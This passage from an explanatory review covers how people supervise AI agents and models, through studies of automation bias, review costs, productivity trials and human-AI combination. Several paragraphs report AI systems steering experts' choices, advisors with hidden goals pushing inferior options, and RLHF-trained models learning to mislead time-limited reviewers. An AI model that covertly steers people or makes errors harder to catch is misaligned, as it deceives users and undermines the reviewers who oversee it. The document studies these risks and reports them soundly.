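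The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. Suppose one combination of measure, method and farms gives an estimated gain of 5%, and another gives 2%. If the threshold for extending the program is 3–4%, an analyst who uses the first combination recommends extending it and one who uses the second recommends ending it, even if the agent never mentions the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

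The participants' own accounts showed little of this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, so poor memory doesn't explain the omission. They may have left the agent out because its suggestion isn't a reason for choosing a statistical method, rather than to hide its influence. But a manager who read only the justifications couldn't have told which choices the analyst had really weighed.

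This trial tested independent judgment and did not measure how well experts detect errors. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted every suggestion could still hand in sound work. The agent seems to have made the work sounder. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent.

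Accepting the agent's choices becomes a problem when others treat the expert's signature as a second opinion. The German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) describes a separate check in which an agent with no instructions to favor anything picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten analysts at different firms accept those defaults, their matching reports contain little more than one opinion.

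The trial's main limitation is that the researchers told the agent to advocate for one option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent might do so more often, so the 86% figure may overstate how often experts follow agents in normal use. The participants also worked on only one task, which used synthetic data, and they knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

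Many participants may also have had no opinion to give up. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a reasonable default is not a serious failing when someone has no preference. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but with 50 participants only a large difference would have been detectable.

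People can also accept worse options without noticing. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which AI advisors had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. The 233 participants made everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. The advisors shifted preferences toward the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and over three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. But the participants weren't experts judging their own field.

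### Why fluent work is hard to review

A junior analyst who doesn't understand a method tends to describe it vaguely, so a reviewer can often tell from the writing where to look for errors. A language model can write as smoothly about a method it has misapplied as about one it has used correctly. This probably makes automation bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it reviewed tested the idea directly.

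A fluent explanation can also support a wrong answer. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time (4.6 divided by 8.9). If the AI is right 95% of the time, the average gain is nearly 4 points. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, even though they make its doctors less likely to catch the AI's remaining errors.

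Training can make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. They gave reviewers three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but reviewers approved more of their answers. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, reviewers accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming problems.

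The models in that study are old. Developers also increasingly reward models for answers that a computer has checked, which should weaken the effect where such checks exist. But the study is direct evidence for part of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the professional fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them. The skipped cleaning step that all 20 of Ma and colleagues' participants missed was an omission. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), a study of agents on long research projects, described similar gaps. One watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without giving reasons.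 Another said the agent silently chose one of five possible directions, and that the choice was a matter of taste.

Requarth distinguishes between noticing a bad suggestion and noticing that one's view of the whole problem has changed. An expert can reject every sentence an AI agent proposes and still end up working on the question the agent raised. He cites an experiment that didn't involve AI, in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Experienced real estate agents relied on those prices as much as students did, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it.

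Reviewers also tend to check less when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify. On a complex task, reviewers are therefore most likely to trust the agent where an independent check would be most useful.

### What helps reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators record their own view before they see the agent's. The judgment-calls trial gives some idea of how much this might help. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. They kept their position in the other 40% of cases, whereas participants overall went against the agent in only 14% of decisions. The trial didn't assign anyone to take a side first, and those who did may have cared more about the decision. Even so, forming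 an opinion first seems to make people somewhat less likely to defer to the agent.

Another remedy is to ask the agent to argue against its own suggestion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents its trial as a test of whether experts still make the decisions that matter, and suggests that agents could argue for each option or ask for the user's view first. The researchers haven't tested either change. Turner would put a standing request in the project's instruction file for the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Since agents follow such files inconsistently, the operator would still have to check that the alternatives appear.

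Some evidence suggests that showing people an agent's choices helps. Pipeline Mag describes two 2026 studies, one from the University of Washington and the other from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, in which researchers showed users decisions the agent had made without asking them. Users deferred to the agent less and considered more alternatives, but spent more time or mental effort on the review. Neither study used coding agents or real stakes. People can also start accepting the choices they are shown by default. One researcher in the *Atlas* interviews said he followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. That may have been good judgment if the recommendations were good.

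A second checker is more promising for errors than for judgment calls. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on naturally occurring language model errors, people preferred its critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

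This division of work makes sense because a critique gives the reviewer a smaller job. A reviewer who reads that line 40 fails on an empty list can test that case instead of searching a thousand lines for errors with no obvious place to start.

The benefit depends on how the operator combines the two checks. Take the first example again, with 5 wrong outputs in 100, and suppose that a second checker also catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs. If the two make their mistakes independently, then:

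| | One reviewer | Act if either objects | Act only if both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| False alarms, out of 95 | 9.5 | 18 | 1 |
| Flags that are right | 24% | 19% | 65% |

When two checkers review the same work, acting if either one objects is suited to tasks where a missed error is dangerous, though it raises nearly twice as many false alarms as using one reviewer. Acting only if both object reduces the number of second looks but misses more errors than one reviewer does. Neither rule helps much if the two checkers miss the same errors, as an agent and its own tests often do.

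*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested whether a second check on an LLM's recommendations helps physicians. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgments of three models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the extra signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

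The improvement could be much smaller or larger than 7.6 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. But the trial was randomized and used planted errors to test professionals, and none of the advice about opposing arguments has yet been tested this way. Unlike a general warning, the signal also shows the physician which recommendation to doubt.

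Such signals could backfire when they are wrong. In a fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If a checker marks a faulty diagnosis as safe, a doctor might therefore skip a check that would have caught the error. An employer who adds a second checker needs to measure how many errors get past the person and the checker together, including those the checker marks as safe.

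## Whether checking and correcting costs less than doing the work

Every hour an operator spends reviewing a model's output is an hour the operator could have spent doing the work. Practitioners reply that review takes a fraction of the time. To test this, their break-even condition needs separate terms for the hours the model takes, m, and the hours the operator spends reviewing, r. If H is the operator's unaided time and w the probability that the output is good enough to use, one try, followed by doing the task by hand if it fails, takes on average

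m + r + (1 − w)H

and saves time only if

m + r < wH

If a task takes a person seven hours, the model finishes it in minutes, and review takes an hour, the model must succeed one time in seven, or 14% of the time, to break even. If it succeeds 48% of the time, the task takes about 4.6 hours on average, a saving of 2.4 hours. The saving depends heavily on review time. If review takes three hours, the break-even success rate rises to 43%, and the same model saves about 20 minutes.

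Experts review faster than newcomers, but they also do the work faster. A maintainer who could make a change in one hour, and needs half an hour to review the model's version, saves time by delegating only if the model succeeds more than half the time. A newcomer who needs eight hours to make the change and two to review it breaks even at a success rate of 25%. The newcomer has more time to save, but is probably also less likely to notice errors.

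### Second attempts and missed errors

After a failure, the operator can ask for another attempt. This saves time on average under the same condition as before, except that w is now the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If that chance stayed at 48%, the operator in the first example should keep asking until an attempt succeeds, and the task would take 2.1 hours on average.

But a failure also suggests that the task is hard for the model. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 16% on the other half, for an average of 48%. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt works drops to 28%, and after two it drops to 19%. An operator who breaks even at a 14% chance of success should then still make a third attempt, while one who breaks even at 27% should stop after the second. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because telling the model what went wrong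 may improve its chances, and repairing a flawed result may be quicker than starting again.

They are optimistic about review, since they assume that the operator recognizes every bad output. Let h be the share of bad outputs that the operator catches and L the hours that each missed one eventually costs. The average total becomes

m + r + (1 − w)hH + (1 − w)(1 − h)L

Only the first three terms appear on a timesheet. An operator who catches 60% of bad outputs finishes the seven-hour task in 3.2 hours on average, compared with 4.6 hours for one who catches them all, but 21% of the faster operator's results are wrong. Using the model still takes less time overall than working unaided if each missed error leads to less than about 18 hours of lost time, assuming that the unaided operator makes no errors.

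The same quantities determine whether to review at all. Catching an error replaces a cost of L with a cost of H, so review pays when

r < (1 − w)h(L − H)

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, the operator catches 60% of its errors, and a missed error wastes 20 hours. Reviewing the seven-hour task then saves time on average only if the review takes less than about 23 minutes. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the limit rises to nearly three hours. Willison's decision to stop reading every line makes sense when a missed error wastes 20 hours, but not when it wastes 100.

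### What GDPval calculated

Mollick took the numbers for his argument from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the best-known attempt to estimate these quantities for professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned examples of their own work into the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval*. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

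For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the human version without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the paper, beat or tied the human version in 47.6% of comparisons.

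An appendix to the paper calculates how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. The professionals estimated that the 220 tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and the graders took 109 minutes to assess a product the first time they saw the task. With these times, a model has to succeed about 27% of the time for the expert to break even, almost twice the 14% in the first example. The table gives the expert's speed in each scenario as a multiple of their unaided speed.

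| | Win rate | Model alone, no review | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying until it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished the task 90 times as fast as the expert, but after counting review and rework, trying it once saves 44 of the expert's 404 minutes. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been better off working alone. The last column assumes that the chance of success never falls after a failure, so it probably overstates the savings from the three stronger models. However, the researchers point out that experts would also get better at prompting and faster at reviewing.

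All of these savings are calculated rather than measured, because no expert in the study finished a task with a model's help.

The calculation may be too harsh on the models, because the appendix defines w as the share of products that graders rated better than the expert's, and a product can be good enough to use without being better. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing products, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An employer who accepted everything else would have to redo about 18% of GPT-5's work, and the expert would be more than twice as fast as before.

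Other simplifications favor the models. The appendix's calculation leaves out the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs to know. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. If the expert needed 45 minutes to write a full request, GPT-5's saving would be gone.

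Multiplying average task length by average success rate can also overstate the time saved, because models won most often on tasks of under two hours, where there is least time to save. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a twelve-hour task would do an average of 1.8 hours of usable work per task. Multiplying the average length, seven hours, by the average success rate, 40%, gives 2.8 hours.

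A review could take an operator more or less time than the graders' 109 minutes. The graders had two products to read, which takes longer, but they could also see from the human version what a good answer contains. An operator has only the model's version and has to work out what is missing from it. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly one in 55 of all its products, involved catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer. The appendix leaves out the cost of those mistakes.

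Scores have risen a lot since then. Mollick cites a score of 72% for GPT-5.2, including ties. With the appendix's times, that score would lower the average to about 222 minutes, which matches his estimate of three hours saved. More recent scores are hard to find. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include one, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026, but the company still uses the benchmark in its economic research. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in businesses' use of its strongest models.

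Two newer benchmarks give a rough idea of w in late 2026. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. With GDPval's times, that success rate would nearly halve the expert's time. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) uses much harder tasks in fields such as chip design and biology, and the best model scored 12%. Some GDPx tasks give partial credit, so this isn't strictly a success rate. If it were, trying the model first would make the work take about 15% longer. Both estimates use review times from other tasks, and a chip design may take far longer than 109 minutes to check.

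### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had typically worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

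The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but their work had actually taken 19% longer. This is a reason to be wary of the practitioners' claims about speed, including Mollick's and Karpathy's estimates of a tenfold gain, though neither man was describing small changes to a large, mature codebase.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the model, reading its output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In terms of the formula, w and H were both low, which is close to the worst case for delegating. H was low because these developers knew their projects well and could have made many of the changes quickly by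 hand.

The tools were also weak by later standards. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study included only 16 developers, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the true effect may have been slight.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

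The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too.

Suppose a developer has six tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and four that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 92 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show no effect from AI. METR thinks this kind of selection excluded only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but AI would probably have helped those the most.

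Some of the remaining data was also doubtful. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others said that having AI changed the kinds of tasks they chose or the quality of the finished work, including how many tests they wrote, so the work done with and without AI wasn't always comparable.

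METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data is only very weak evidence of how much. The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but not good evidence of time saved, given how wrong the first group was about its own speed. Developers may also prefer agents because the work is less tiring. One compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

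METR has since tried a different method, using conversations from April and May 2026 that Anthropic made available in aggregate form. Claude estimates how long each piece of work would have taken without AI, and METR compares this with the time it actually took (Anthropic, 2026). Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but H is now Claude's estimate, although its estimates did correlate with known times from an earlier study of developers. The comparison also doesn't measure how many results were correct, so if people stopped checking because they trusted the newer models more, that would count as time saved.

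### What happens to review when output doubles

A trial of single tasks doesn't measure what happens when everyone in a company produces more work for colleagues to check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

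The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers with their own past output and with coworkers in the same months, and estimate that each person's use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

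The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

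People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 39 got a written human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 65 got one. The number without one rose from 61 to 245. Reviewing a change properly did not take much less work than before, and the company coped mainly by doing it for a smaller share of the changes.

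Reducing human review may have been a sensible choice. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious errors, reverts should have risen when review decreased. But an error has to be noticed before anyone reverts it, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss service failures, undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. These all belong to L in the formula, and much of L arises after a study has ended.

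After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same person in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come from a shortage of reviewers' time. This makes a change take longer to merge even when nobody spends more time working on it.

The uneven gains fit METR's first trial. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Engineers' seniority made little difference to their gains. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

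Measuring m in hours makes it easy to overlook the money spent on the model. The company's average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's salary but more than ten times the amount nine months earlier.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its gain as closer to an upper limit than an average. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. Savelieva notes that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the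 value they deliver.

### From code written to software released

The gains from AI seem smaller when more work remains after the code is written. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

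A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size even if all the extra code were good. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it, fitting it together and getting approval. If people write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they release about 30% more. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth writing. The download figures suggest this, though new programs also have to compete for the same users.

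Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomized trial of quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The company gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them, along with a control group, for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and were more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking that results held up under other assumptions (39% against 28%).

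The scientists given Claude Code did not clearly finish more papers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, estimates a 3.5% rise in papers submitted or posted, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to 14.5%. An automated grader scored their papers about as high as those of the 560 researchers in the control group.

This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it first appears. The interval includes a rise in papers as large as the rise in projects. Six months is also short for academic work, and a project begun in March may not be ready to submit by September. Many people in the control group used AI too, and the free access ended after two months, so the two groups differed only somewhat in how much they used AI. A fair number of researchers thought the access was worth paying for: 31% of those who had received it free bought a subscription after the free period,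 compared with 14% of the control group.

The trial also shows how comparing users with non-users, without random assignment, can overstate the effect of coding agents. Anthropic followed 248 researchers who had already adopted the agents on their own. They posted 27% more papers than the others, and their papers scored higher on quality. Randomly assigned access raised the number of papers by an estimated 3.5%, so much of the difference probably reflects who chooses to adopt such tools early, although the early adopters had also had longer to learn to use them.

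### When supervision pays

The formula with missed errors can be applied to different kinds of work. The figures below are invented, and all times are in hours.

| | Unaided | Review | Model succeeds | Bad outputs caught | Cost of a missed error | Average with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine script with good automatic tests | 4 | 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Routine job in an unfamiliar programming language | 6 | 1 | 80% | 50% | 6 | 2.2 |
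| Small fix in code the operator knows well | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 4 | 1.1 |
| Analysis behind an expensive decision | 10 | 3 | 60% | 50% | 100 | 25 |

Automatic tests shorten the review of the script and catch more errors, but they help only with errors that someone thought to test for. If no tests exist, the calculation should also include the time it takes to write them.

The job in an unfamiliar language saves the most time, even though the operator misses half of the errors, because it would take so long by hand and a mistake does little harm. It also helps that the job is routine. An operator doing difficult work in an unfamiliar field has just as much time to save, but the model is more likely to fail and the operator is less likely to notice. The small fix resembles the tasks in METR's first trial. Checking the model's attempt takes half as long as making the fix by hand, so there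 is little time to save even when the attempt succeeds.

Almost all of the 25 hours for the analysis come from missed errors. The table assumes that an expert working alone makes none, which favors the expert. If the expert would get the analysis wrong more than 15% of the time, using the model saves time even on this task. An error rate that high is plausible, since more than half of the analyses done without AI in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial had serious flaws.

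Better review can also bring the last case close to break-even. If the operator catches 90% of the bad outputs instead of half, the average falls to 10.6 hours. With the original reviewer, a model that succeeds 90% of the time lowers the average to 8.5 hours. But if the operator then grows used to good work and catches only 20% of the bad outputs, the average rises to 11.2 hours, more than the analysis would have taken by hand.

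## Whether a person still adds anything to a stronger model

Most of the comparisons so far are between an operator using a model and the same person working without one. Once the model outperforms the person, an employer can also let it work alone. The operator then has to improve on what the model would have produced, or the supervision wastes time and adds errors.

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that measured the person, the AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and reported the result as Hedges' g. If the standard deviation is ten points, a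 g of 0.2 is a difference of two points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The second effect varied widely between tasks.

| Type of comparison | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
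| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for an improving model. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

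People had to correct at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, and more if they overturned any of its correct answers. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. If they corrected a third of the AI's errors, for example, they must have overturned about 18% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which would explain both results, but they did not test this.

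The technology in these experiments is outdated. Few used generative AI, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options, which is unlike building software. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising capable models, points out that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. The method also makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because picking the better of two measured scores favors whichever happened to come out high.

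### Newer experiments, same average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments still don't measure how the AI does by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing agent from another company found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers, but the researchers made only small checks themselves and ask for larger independent ones. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models in it are older than the ones people use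 now.

Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to support much of a conclusion. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with both augmentation and complementarity (p = 0.031 for complementarity). The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

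*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is an exception to the average loss, because people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. The model raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its correct answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, though, and a current one would leave people less to add.

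How much a person can add depends partly on whether they make different mistakes from the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated, because both draw on the same literature, data sets and conventional assumptions. A scientist who learned the field from the same papers the model was trained on may find the model's errors plausible.

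### Why two good forecasters can do worse together

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and would remain even if people were never tired or biased. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider two or more forecasters who each estimate the probability that the answer to a question is yes. The forecasters are calibrated, meaning that when one says 60%, the answer is yes in 60% of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them or following the most confident forecaster.

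The theorem concerns a very low standard, that the combined answers should never be less accurate than the worst forecaster's. Peng and colleagues prove that a rule can guarantee this only if it always follows the same forecaster, except when another forecaster is completely certain. Any rule that combines the forecasts in other cases will sometimes be less accurate than every forecaster it draws on.

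An invented example with 34 patients shows how this can happen. A doctor and a model each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Who has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | All |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | None |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | None |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | All |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | None |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | None |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. Of the five patients the doctor gives a 60% chance of being ill, three are ill, and of the 15 she gives a 20% chance, three are ill. The same is true of the model. If any estimate over 50% counts as a yes, each alone makes five mistakes.

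Following the more confident of the two produces six errors. In all six cases the patient is ill, and one estimate of the chance of illness is 60% while the other is 20%. The 20% is further from 50%, so the patient is classified as not ill. Averaging does no better, because the average is 40%, which is still below 50%.

The general proof uses the same method. Peng and colleagues take a combination of forecasts for which the rule overrules a forecaster, construct cases in which the rule is wrong, and add enough other cases to keep every forecaster calibrated. They repeat this for each forecaster and pool the results.

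Calibration describes each forecaster separately, so it doesn't show how often the doctor is right when the model disagrees with her. A hospital that had recorded both estimates and the outcomes could discover that, among its patients, a 60% and a 20% together always mean disease, and use that pattern to get all 34 right. The pattern might fail at the next hospital, which is why the theorem allows no general rule. This is also a reason to record when operators and agents disagree and who turns out to be right.

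The exception for certainty suggests a safer arrangement, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 cases right, including seven of the ten about which an expert feels certain. Overriding the model on those ten raises the total to 93 if the expert is right about all of them, but lowers it to 89 if she is right about only six. The guarantee requires certainty that is always justified, and people often feel certain when they shouldn't.

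The theorem is narrower than its name might suggest. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict that combinations usually fail, as the bird images show. It applies when performance is measured by the number of correct yes-or-no answers. If performance is measured by the squared error of the probabilities instead, simple averaging is never worse than the worst forecaster. The proof also doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

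Besides merging their opinion with the agent's, an operator can run the program on an awkward input, open the cited source or phone the client, and any of these may produce evidence that neither had before. The theorem doesn't cover such checks, and applies more closely to an operator who reads a finished analysis and decides whether it seems right.

### Doctors, models and both

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons, because researchers can give doctors and models the same written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases using either GPT-4 and their usual reference works or the reference works alone. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than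 the physicians without it.

The physicians could have gained most of that advantage by accepting what the model wrote. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own.

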